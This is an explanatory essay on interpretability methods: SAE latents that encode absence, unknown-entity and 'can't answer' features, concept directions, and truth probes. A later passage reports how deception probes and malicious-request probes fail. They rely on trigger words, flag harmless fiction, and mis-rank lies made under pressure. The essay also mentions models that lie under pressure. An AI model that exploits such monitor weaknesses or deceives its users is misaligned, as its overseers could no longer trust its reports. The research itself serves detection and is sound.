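Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found features that at first seem to encode an absence. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels. The model divides an image into small squares and computes an activation for each. For many ImageNet classes, such as rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the latents that matter most for classification is active around the animal but not on it. Fel and colleagues call these latents "Elsewhere" concepts.

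Fel and colleagues suggest that an "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits represents a rabbit being in the image but not at this position. It isn't a background detector, because it becomes inactive when the rabbit disappears from the image. Let r be 1 if there is a rabbit anywhere in the image and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if there is one at this position and 0 otherwise. The latent then behaves like ReLU(r − p), which is 1 if the rabbit is elsewhere and 0 if it is here or if there is no rabbit.

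Whether this is an encoded absence depends on where we add the concept. Adding a rabbit to an empty field raises the latent's value on the surrounding grass, so the latent doesn't encode the absence of rabbits from the image. But if the image already has a rabbit elsewhere, adding another at the latent's position should lower the latent's value there, so the latent may encode the absence of a rabbit at that position.

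Fel and colleagues give good evidence that the latent depends on the rabbit's presence. They hid random parts of the images, using 8,000 versions for each explanation, and found that the animal mattered most to the latent's value. The evidence that the latent is inhibited at the animal's position is weaker. The latent is inactive there, but this could be due to a lack of overlap rather than inhibition. The SAE also keeps only about eight latents per position, so others may be stronger on the rabbit.

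Fel and colleagues also mention a simpler interpretation, in which the model spreads evidence for the rabbit over other parts of the image. This would be useful because the classifier averages over all positions, so some of the evidence would remain if something covered part of the rabbit.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

All of these results come from image networks, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. Inhibition also occurs in language models, for example when attention heads lower the score of a negated answer. But to find an encoded absence, we need a feature that is active by default and becomes less active when a concept is present.

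In 2025, researchers traced such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays and asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan and said it could find no definitive record of Batkin. Using a learned dictionary similar to an SAE, the researchers found a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active on almost any question to the assistant activate this group, so the model declines to answer by default. Features for familiar people and known answers inhibit the group.

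Let q be 1 if a question is addressed to the assistant, and k be 1 if it is about something familiar. The "can't answer" features then behave roughly like ReLU(q − k), the same construction as ReLU(y − x). To test the inhibition, the researchers raised the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. The "can't answer" features weakened, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Lowering the "known answer" features on the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

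However, raising the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal values. The researchers conclude they had found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found related latents in Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for SAE latents that, across all four types, were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. One latent for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

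Steering with these latents changed whether the model answered. Raising the unknown-entity latent made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Preventing the model's weights from writing to that latent's direction greatly reduced refusals. Raising the known-entity latent reduced them slightly and in one case made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also strong, with a steering vector about twice as long as the activation it changed.

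The unknown-entity latent seems to affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the unknown-entity latent, these heads attended less to the name, even when the entity was known.

### An absence or a positive state?

We could describe the unknown-entity latent as encoding the absence of familiarity or the presence of unfamiliarity. Both descriptions cover the same names, since a name that isn't familiar is unfamiliar. The definition of encoded absence doesn't determine which one is right. Replacing "Michael Batkin" with "Michael Jordan" should lower the latent's value, and we can describe that change as adding familiarity or removing unfamiliarity.

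The latent might be active on any name unless the model recognises it, or only when there is specific evidence that something is wrong, such as the odd spelling of "Joordan". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence favours the first account. Ordinary first names activate the "unknown name" features, and inhibiting features for known entities in another prompt made the "unknown name" features stronger.

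The evidence from Gemma is less direct. Ferrando and colleagues selected latents by how much more often they were active on one kind of entity than on the other. This measures a lack of overlap, so it doesn't show that the known-entity latent inhibits the unknown-entity one. An SAE could also produce these two latents by splitting a single axis that runs from unfamiliar to familiar. The misspelt name is consistent with both explanations, but the latent was also active on "Wilson Brown", which isn't an obvious alteration of a famous name.

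Ferrando and colleagues also discarded latents that were active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. This ruled out a latent that responds only to the absence of familiarity. Such a latent would work like ReLU(1 − k) and be active on words such as "the" and "soup", which don't name a familiar person either. The latents they kept are closer to ReLU(y − k), where y is 1 for a name.

Such a latent gives later layers a positive signal like any other. The signal is high for unfamiliar names, and later layers can use it to reduce attention or promote a refusal. So it is reasonable to describe the latent as activated by absence and as representing unfamiliarity to later layers.

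But a model can recognise a subject and still lack the fact it is asked for. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one that he didn't write. Features for known entities were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) suggests another reason for invented answers. A model may represent some relations by a general scheme that produces a plausible answer for any subject, which would make it harder to detect that the specific fact is missing.

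Some latents for missing information respond to something present in the text. In an older Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, distinguishing the two with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about missing information, such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". A researcher could compute a direction for this concept by averaging examples of such text, as for "hot".

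## What can a direction mean when its concept has no instances?

Researchers compute directions from texts, so a concept can have a direction even if it has no instances. Unicorns are an easy case, because people often write about them. If no text describes a concept, researchers have to combine other directions or make up sentences about it. Both methods give a vector even for a contradiction such as "round square", so getting a vector is not evidence that the model has the concept.

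### Unicorns have mentions but no members

The mean of zero examples is undefined. Setting it to zero by convention wouldn't help, because the difference of means would then be −mean(contrast set), the same vector for every concept without examples.

Unicorns don't exist, but a researcher can still compute a direction for them by averaging the activations from sentences that mention them and subtracting the average for a contrast set. The direction depends on which contrast set the researcher chooses. Suppose an activation has three numbers, for being horse-like, horned and fictional. Unicorns are at (1, 1, 1), horses at (1, 0, 0) and mermaids at (0, 0, 1). Subtracting horses from unicorns gives (0, 1, 1), a direction for horns and fiction. Subtracting mermaids instead gives (1, 1, 0), which has no component for fiction, so a real horse wearing a false horn would score as high as a unicorn.

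The mentions also use the word in different ways. "Unicorn" is an animal in the forest in a fairy tale, part of a statement that unicorns don't exist in an encyclopedia, and possibly a valuable start-up in a business report. An average over these mentions mixes all three uses.

Philosophers who identify a concept with its instances face a similar difficulty. One view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* treats the concept of a star as the set of all stars. "Unicorn" and "round square" would then be the same concept, because both sets are empty. If unicorns are possible, including possible instances would separate these two, but it would not separate "round square" from "married bachelor", because neither can have instances. Directions computed from mentions of a concept avoid this problem, since people write different sentences about round squares and married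 bachelors.

Models can also tell familiar fiction from reality when asked. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test that uses prompts such as "Is X real or fictional? It is" and compares the probabilities of the two answers. The tested models included 25 that were each fine-tuned on a single fact. On average, these gave "real" a probability of 0.988 for real things and 0.063 for well-known fictional ones. They were worse at telling real things from newly invented ones, as fine-tuning reduced the gap in probability between the two from 0.938 to 0.620.

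### A concept missing only from the examples

If the researcher's examples omit "scalding", the best remedy is to collect sentences about scalding soup. Estimating the mean for "scalding" from the means of neighbouring concepts works only if the concepts are suitably arranged.

Suppose a researcher has averages for every day except Monday. If the days lie on a circle, the researcher can find the circle from the other six, and Monday should be in the middle of the gap between Sunday and Tuesday. But if all seven days are equally far apart, Monday differs from the rest along a dimension that the other six don't use, so extending the lines between them won't reach it.

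Missing examples can also make a concept too narrow. In *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*, Rice (2013) imagines someone who has met no dogs except Great Danes. If her concept of a dog consists of stored perceptions of them, she may not recognise a Chihuahua as a dog.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that directions can be less narrow than this. The researchers studied four categories of sentence, illustrated by chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they computed a difference-of-means direction from closely matched sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking it inside a sigh. All the impossible sentences used to compute the directions broke laws of physics. They then tested the directions on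 other datasets, including one with biological impossibilities, such as someone about to be born with two wings.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified pairs of sentences at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did, and sometimes much better. Sentence frequency probably doesn't explain this, since the four categories in the original set are about equally common in text, according to an earlier estimate. But the test only compares the scores of two sentences, so it doesn't show that we can tell from a single sentence's score whether the event is possible.

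### Composing a combination that no text mentions

Text can supply instances that the world lacks, as it does for unicorns, and for "scalding" once someone has collected the sentences. It can't do this for every concept, because any training text is finite and language allows indefinitely many descriptions. Presumably no text mentions an otter-shaped tax form, yet anyone who knows the words understands the phrase.

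The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose theory Rice criticises, explains such cases as a change to one attribute, much like the earlier model for phrases such as "red vegetable". A person can think of a purple apple by replacing "red" with "purple" in their default idea of an apple. Prinz thinks people fall back on purely rule-based combination when they lack relevant background knowledge and remembered examples. A language model is in much the same position with a combination that no text mentions.

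For activations, the corresponding substitution is

purple apple ≈ red apple + (purple plum − red plum)

where each phrase stands for a mean activation. The estimate is exact if changing the colour shifts the activation equally for apples and plums. Adding a "purple" direction to an "apple" direction is riskier, because the "apple" direction may already include redness and nothing removes it.

The same formula fails for "hot dog". It starts from "cold dog" and adds the shift from "cold soup" to "hot soup", which should give a warm animal. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) examined the actual shift in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. He subtracted the activation at the end of "The cold dog was" from the one at the end of "The hot dog was" and applied the logit lens to the difference. From layer 8 onwards, the top tokens included "fried", "crispy" and "delicious".

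These particular tokens aren't a reliable code for the concept. Tuomi compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All five made the distinction, but their top ten tokens hardly overlapped.

A combination that no text mentions can't have an idiomatic meaning like that of "hot dog", which comes from how people use the phrase. Its parts can still interact, though. A paper submarine is probably a toy, although neither word suggests one. A researcher can check for such interactions by writing sentences about the combination, since a model computes an activation for any prompt, including one about an otter-shaped tax form. If the mean activation over these sentences is close to the composed estimate, the model combines the parts nearly additively.

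Steering experiments have tested a simpler kind of composition. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding one vector for a language and another for a behaviour, such as conciseness, works reliably if each has a suitable layer and strength. It worked better when the vectors were closer to right angles. This makes sense, because adding β times the conciseness vector changes the language score by

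β × v(concise) · v(language)

which is zero at right angles. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), trained gates adjust the strengths to the context, and this preserved more of the models' general knowledge than constant strengths did.

But the training text surely includes concise answers in many languages, even if the examples for each direction don't. The experiments therefore support composition for concepts that the researcher's examples omit, but they are only indirect evidence about concepts with no instances, such as otter-shaped tax forms.

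### Round squares

People write about round squares mostly as examples of something impossible. A direction computed from these mentions might represent philosophical talk about impossibility, in which case "married bachelor" would also score high on it.

Combining the directions for "round" and "square" doesn't reveal that a round square is impossible either. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for round and −1 for square, and the second is 1 for any shape. Round things are at (1, 1) and squares at (−1, 1), so their average is (0, 1), which could equally represent a shape not specified as round or square. If the network instead uses one number for "round" and another for "square", a round square is at (1, 1) and gets the full score for both, just as a round table would if the two numbers were for "round" and "table".

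A single score can also merge different kinds of impossibility. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated both as having almost no chance of happening. Lepori and colleagues found that models separate these categories. The directions that distinguish inconceivable sentences from the others appear in smaller models and earlier layers than those for finer distinctions, such as improbable versus impossible.

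This evidence doesn't extend to round squares, because Lepori and colleagues' inconceivable sentences don't include contradictions of this kind. Chilling a drink with yesterday is inconceivable because yesterday is the wrong kind of thing to chill a drink with, whereas "round" and "square" both apply to shapes but exclude each other.

### Every vector gives every text a score

We can compute h · v for any activation h and any vector v, so even a random vector gives every text a score, and some texts will score higher than others. A high score for "round square" on a composed direction can therefore come from the arithmetic alone, and isn't enough to show anything about the model.

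Good results on new sentences don't establish what a direction represents. Suppose a researcher writes 100 sentences about T4, the soup grade introduced after the model's training, and computes a direction from half of them. The other half will probably score high too, because they contain the same words. The direction might respond only to the string "T4", or it might respond to an idea the model puts together from the prompt, such as soup at 70 degrees, or to a concept the model already had under another name. If the direction still worked after the researcher renamed the grade, that would rule out the first explanation but wouldn't decide between the other two.

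### Invented entities as a third class

Truth directions sort statements into true and false, and a statement about an invented city doesn't fit well into either class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third class in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it enough, as false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and as "neither" if it doesn't support either one enough.

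They made statements that no model could have learned about by inventing names, chaining short letter sequences in the proportions found in real names. They then discarded any names they found in databases, word lists or web searches. Of the 500 city names generated, 219 remained. The statements include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". The three datasets, on cities, medicines and word meanings, also contain true and false statements, for a total of between 6,903 and 8,500 statements each. About half are negated.

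Many earlier truth probes use only the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe uses all the tokens, because the most informative position may be elsewhere. They train it in three stages:

1. A linear classifier learns to separate, for example, true statements from all others, on the assumption that only a few tokens in each true statement carry the signal.
2. The highest-scoring tokens get a positive label, but only if they belong to the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens get a negative label.
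3. A second linear classifier learns from these labels.

The researchers trained one such classifier for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", and converted the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A final calibration step lets the probe abstain if the evidence doesn't favour a single label.

They tested the probe on 16 models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient without abstention, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

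| Training statements | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe finds something the three subjects share, although the scores may be slightly too high because they come from the best layer for each model and dataset. Probes trained only on true and false statements handled the third class badly. In Llama-3-8B, a difference-of-means probe calibrated to reject statements that resembled neither class still labelled most statements about invented cities as true or false.

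Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models along the "true" direction just before the answer, for example after "The city of Riga is in". They checked whether this changed the probability of the right answer more than that of random tokens. At the higher of two strengths, the difference was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 24 for the difference of means and 40 for Bürger and colleagues' method. But they didn't steer along the "neither" direction, so this experiment isn't evidence that models use the third class.

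It is also unclear what the third class represents. All its examples contain made-up names, so a probe that detects unfamiliar strings would do well on all three subjects, much as the unknown-entity latents respond to unfamiliar names. Statements from well-known fiction could help, because their names are familiar but don't refer to anything real.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) includes fictional statements, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. The researchers placed 100 fictional or invented statements before a question about a true statement and counted how often a model stopped calling the true statement true. For statements about cities, the median rate across 21 models was 51% or 53% after invented statements, depending on how the researchers generated the names. The rate was 27%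 after fictional statements, and 17% when all the fictional statements were true within their stories.

So models do respond differently to familiar fiction and invented names. The prompt could cause part of this difference, since 100 statements about places nobody has heard of might make "neither" seem like the expected answer. When the researchers instead retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, the median share of true statements that it no longer classified as true was below 8% on every dataset.

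A model may also recognise that a concept is invented and still answer questions about it as if it were real. *Shared Imagination* (2024) reports that models, when asked directly, could often tell that a paragraph described an invented concept, but they were much less likely to choose "the concept does not exist" when answering a question about it.

### Are "true" and "false" still opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. They report an effective rank, which is 1 for two vectors on the same line and 2 for two vectors of equal length at right angles. The rank averaged 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for a three-way probe trained only on last tokens. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related but distinct, rather than as two ends of one axis.

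The contrast sets could produce this result by themselves. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, u), where u measures how unfamiliar the names are. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites along the first number. But the "true" probe compares true statements with both other classes, and the "false" probe does the same for false ones. With classes of equal size, the differences of means are

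true = (1.5, −u/2)

false = (−1.5, −u/2)

Both directions point away from unfamiliar names. Their cosine is −0.8 if u is 1 and 0 if u is 3. The full probe's two directions have something else in common, because the probe also learns to separate the end of a claim from earlier words such as "The city of". This could explain why they are less opposed than those of the last-token probe. The probes' contrast sets have the same structure, although the probes aren't differences of means.

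Leaving out the third class wouldn't show whether the model represents true and false as opposites, because the "false" direction would then be the reverse of the "true" direction by construction. A better test would compare true statements, and separately false ones, with claims that are about familiar things but that the model is unsure of. In the example, these claims would be at (0, 0), and the two directions would be exact opposites.

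### What a score in the middle can mean

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a truth score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate the classes. It could also mean that the statement is neither true nor false for the model. Suppose the score depends only on T − F, where T is the model's support for a claim and F is its support for the negation. Then even a perfect probe couldn't distinguish uncertainty from "neither", because T and F can be equal in both cases.

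| Claim | T | F | T − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Uncertain, with evidence on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| About an invented city | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balanced evidence and no evidence give the same difference, T − F. A second number, such as the sum T + F, would distinguish them. The consistency condition that Burns and colleagues used doesn't let this sum vary, because it requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Calibrating the score can't distinguish the two cases, since statements with the same score get the same calibrated result.

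Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition of "neither" has the same ambiguity. If enough support means at least 0.7, the uncertain claim and the one about the invented city both count as "neither", because T and F are below 0.7 in both rows. Their datasets use only invented entities for this class, so the results don't show how the probe classifies uncertain claims about real entities. The researchers suggest testing facts from after a model's training and texts that reflect human uncertainty. Claims about real towns that are rare in a model's training data would also help distinguish a probe for missing knowledge, which should often label them "neither", from a probe for made-up names, which should not.

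## Which tests show what a direction encodes?

A direction encodes "hot" only if it gives sensible scores to texts that resemble descriptions of hot things but don't say that anything is hot. Researchers can check this with five groups of texts: those that assert the concept, assert its opposite, deny the concept, discuss something unrelated, or negate something unrelated. Recent datasets for concept probes mostly leave out opposites and denials, so a probe can score well on these datasets and still treat "not hot" as "hot". Even if a direction passes every test, the model may not use it.

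### Three directions called "hot"

The two-number network from the first section had no number for negation. Suppose a network has three numbers, which represent whether a text is about temperature, how hot its subject is, and whether it contains a negation. Hot sentences are at (1, 1, 0) and cold ones are at (1, −1, 0). "The soup is not hot" is at (1, −0.3, 1), which is slightly on the cold side. "The train is late" is at (0, 0, 0), and "The train is not late" is at (0, 0, 1).

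Subtracting the unrelated sentences from the hot ones gives the direction (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the cold ones gives (0, 2, 0), and subtracting the denied mentions gives (0, 1.3, −1). The table shows the dot products.

| Text | Hot minus unrelated | Hot minus cold | Hot minus "not hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is hot | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| The soup is cold | 0 | −2 | −1.3 |
| The soup is not hot | 0.7 | −0.6 | −1.39 |
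| The train is late | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The train is not late | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Hot soup has the highest score on all three directions, and each direction separates it perfectly from its own contrast set. As in the two-number network, "hot minus unrelated" doesn't separate cold soup from an unrelated text. "Hot minus 'not hot'" gives the train that isn't late a score of −1, close to the score for cold soup, so this direction partly encodes affirmative wording.

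The sentences about trains can repair this. As with "not a gas", comparing two differences removes the shared effect of "not":

(hot − "not hot") − (late − "not late") = (0, 1.3, −1) − (0, 0, −1) = (0, 1.3, 0)

The result depends only on temperature. In a real network, the repair works only if "not" shifts the activations by the same amount for soup as for trains.

### How recent datasets choose their negatives

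In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They gave GPT-4o sentences from old books and asked it to write pairs of new sentences with a similar structure. One sentence in each pair had to imply the concept, while the negative example had to be irrelevant to it, "not even showing the opposite". They then discarded pairs that contained the concept's name or a close synonym, to keep the task from becoming trivial.

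Their "ambition" direction is therefore a version of "hot minus unrelated". "She is content where she is" and "She isn't ambitious" belong in neither set, so the data can't show how the probe treats them. However, not every negative example is unrelated to its concept. In one of those for envy, the speaker seems to hope Jack will excel at running, which is close to the opposite of envy.

In Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe was 91% accurate at layer 15, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers randomised the labels or the input tokens in the training data. These controls show that the probe depends on real information in the activations, but they don't show which difference between the two sets it detects. A probe trained on the average of the token vectors, before any layer had combined the words with their context, still reached 87%, so vocabulary was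 enough to classify most examples, even without the word "ambition".

Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran the probes word by word through 50 stories for each concept. Each story had 32 sentences, only 2 of which implied the concept. On average, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in those 2 sentences and fell below 0.5 in the rest. But the rest had nothing to do with ambition, so the stories don't show how the probe responds when a character gives up an ambition.

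*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test for 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The contrast set was 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model under study. The evaluation also used "hard negatives", which contain a related word in a different sense. For the concept of hot soup, a hard negative might be a sentence about a boil on someone's neck.

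Hard negatives can expose a probe that responds to a word regardless of its meaning, but they are neither opposites nor denials. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the contrast set, so the difference of means may include a difference in style. The hard negatives partly check for this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. Still, a classifier that only counted words had an average AUC of 0.914, not far below the 0.942 for the difference of means.

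### How much does the contrast matter in practice?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for deception in Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe by comparing activations on the same factual statements after two different instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens, then tested the probes on samples from three other datasets.

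The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor (they tried only three layers in Gemma), but they support the conclusion from the invented network that a different contrast gives a different detector, even with the same facts and the same model.

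A poor contrast can even make a probe rank examples in the wrong order. On one dataset, in which the model is under pressure to lie, the probe built from the standard pair of instructions had an AUC of 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697, though that figure may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best probe using the same dataset.

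More specific instructions don't guarantee a more specific direction. The probes for forgery, white lies, exaggeration and three other kinds of deception gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. The forgery probe detected forgery almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but so did many of the other probes. Someone who tested the forgery probe only on forgeries would label it too narrowly.

### Do probes fire on denied mentions?

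None of these three studies tests negated mentions of a concept, such as "not hot", as a separate group, and the evidence from other work is mostly indirect. CLIP ranks pictures of cats highly for "no cat", and some truth classifiers fail on negated facts, but neither result comes from a probe for an ordinary concept such as "hot".

Probes respond to texts that merely look like examples of the concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests rely on trigger words and typical phrasing, and do poorly when the test data control for these patterns. In one set of tests, their accuracy fell by 63 to 81 percentage points on cleaned texts. A probe that relies on trigger words would probably also respond to a sentence that uses them in a denial.

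Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A probe based on instructions about outright lies classified the same answer correctly. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

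The invented network suggests that the result for denied mentions could vary between models and layers. On "hot minus unrelated", the probe's boundary is at 1, halfway between the two averages. "The soup is not hot" scores 0.7, so the probe correctly classifies it as not hot. If the network weakened "hot" less and put the sentence at (1, 0.4, 1), the sentence would score 1.4 and the probe would classify it as hot.

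A probe's result also depends on how it combines token scores. Taking the highest score in a passage can flag the whole passage because of one word, even if the rest of the passage negates the concept. Averaging over all the tokens makes the result less sensitive to a single word, but can miss a brief assertion in a long passage.

### A procedure for naming a direction

1. State the claimed concept and what a low score should mean: the opposite, the negation or a different topic.
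2. Collect texts for all five groups, with similar lengths, styles and authors.
3. Report the distribution of scores in each group.
4. Change the mixture of texts in the contrast set, and test the direction where the concept is rare.
5. Test wordings of negation that didn't appear in the examples used to compute the direction.
6. Read the lowest-scoring texts as well as the highest-scoring ones.
7. Steer with both signs, and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length.

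The table gives the name that each pattern of scores would justify for a candidate "hot" direction.

| Hot | Cold | Not hot | Unrelated | Unrelated, negated | Justified name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Low | Low | Temperature as a topic |
| High | Low | High | Low | Low | Mention of heat |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Hot versus everything else |
| High | Low | Below hot | Middle | Middle | Axis from cold to hot |
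| High | High | Low | High | Low | Affirmative wording |
| High | Low | Low | Middle | Low | Heat mixed with affirmative wording |

"Hot minus cold" is an axis between opposites, and "hot minus 'not hot'" mixes heat with affirmative wording. "Hot minus unrelated" doesn't exactly match any row. It scores cold and unrelated texts alike, as a direction for "hot versus everything else" should, but it gives texts that mention heat only to deny it about a third of the full score, so an accurate name would include that exception. A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite, so its direction can't qualify as an axis.

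### Distributions, class balance and unseen wordings

High accuracy alone doesn't justify naming a direction after a concept. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), probes deliberately built to exploit accidental correlations were almost as accurate as standard probes. The average score of each group is more informative, but it can hide differences within the group. If a model processes "not" correctly but ignores "never", half of the denied mentions might score −1 and the other half 1, which averages to 0.

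The zero of a score is arbitrary, so a distribution of scores also needs a reference point. Natarajan and colleagues subtract the median score on a set of ordinary instructions, so zero represents typical text. For "hot", the unrelated sentences could provide the reference point.

Class balance matters in two ways. One is the mixture of texts in the contrast set. If a share q of the contrast set is cold sentences and the rest are unrelated, the direction in the invented network is

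v = (1 − q, 1 + q, 0)

Hot soup still scores 2, but cold soup scores −2q. With 10% cold sentences it scores −0.2, almost the same as a late train, and with 50% it scores −1. A researcher who collects "everything that isn't hot" without counting the cold sentences therefore can't say what a low score means. (Polarity needs balancing as well, as it does for truth directions.)

The share of flagged texts that actually contain the concept also depends on how common the concept is where people use the probe. Suppose a probe detects 90% of hot texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of all texts are hot, about 95% of the flagged texts are hot. If only 1% are hot, the figure falls to about 15%, although the AUC is the same. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. The ranking of the methods changed little,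 though two of the weaker ones got much worse.

Tests of negation also need varied wording. In CLIP's text vectors, Alshehri and colleagues found that the negation signal was strongest for "not a X" (alignment 0.65), compared with "without a X" (0.59), "lacking a X" (0.55) and "no X" (0.53). A direction that works for "not" may work less well for "no". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) describes other forms to choose from, including a type that uses words such as "except" and "besides", as in "every soup except the hot one".

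### The highest and lowest scores

Looking only at the highest-scoring texts can be misleading. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined the 20 highest-scoring documents for each of 171 emotions. Only 148 of the 3,420 documents contained the emotion's name. A text can describe fear without using the word, so the low count isn't a failure in itself. But the highest score within an emotional passage could fall on an incidental digit, so it doesn't reliably show where the emotion is.

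The texts that score lowest on a direction for "hot" help to show whether it is an axis from cold to hot or only marks the presence of heat. If those texts are about cold things, the direction may be an axis, but a mixture of unrelated subjects suggests that low scores only mean "not hot". For a latent that can't be negative, the researcher needs the value before the cut-off, as in the search for encoded absences.

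A latent can also be inactive on texts that do contain its concept. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measures a problem called feature absorption. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", an SAE may learn one latent for pigs and another for mammals except pigs. The "mammal" latent would then be inactive on a text about a pig, though the network may well represent the pig as a mammal. The texts that assert the concept should therefore cover its different kinds, such as boiling, scalding and merely hot soup.

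### Steering with both signs

In the invented network, subtracting a direction from a hot sentence again moves it to the direction's contrast set, so subtracting "hot minus 'not hot'" produces a denied mention. A researcher can sort a real model's outputs into the five groups and see which group results from adding the direction and which from subtracting it. If adding the direction makes the model write about heat but subtracting it only changes the subject, the results support the name "hot" but not "an axis from cold to hot". If adding and subtracting both mostly damage the text, as random directions often do, the steering results don't support any name.

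Nguyen and colleagues took several precautions that would also suit tests of other concepts. They used different predicates to compute the negation direction, to choose its strength and to test it, so success couldn't depend on reusing the same verbs. They counted only sentences whose negation the model translated correctly without the intervention. People also judged the steered outputs of one model, and agreed with the automatic evaluation for 96.5% of short sentences and 93.7% of longer ones.

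Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. Wu and colleagues had a language model give each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
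|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe was almost as good as the difference of means at detection but less than half as good at steering. The SAE latents did worse than the probe at detection but better at steering. Wu and colleagues note that the automatically generated labels may partly explain the latents' results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

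These scores, like the safety scores for AbsTopK, only measure movement towards a concept, so a high score isn't evidence that the direction is an axis between two opposites.

### What the tests cannot settle

Many different directions would produce the same gaps between the five groups' average scores. Five averages can differ in at most four independent ways, so in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a researcher could change the direction along at least 4,092 dimensions without changing those gaps. Tests on individual texts and steering rule out some of these directions, but two that pass the same tests may still score other texts differently. For example, they may differ on "Is the soup hot?", which neither asserts nor denies anything, or "He said the soup was hot", which leaves open whether it was. Testing such sentences directly would show whether the direction's name applies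 to them.

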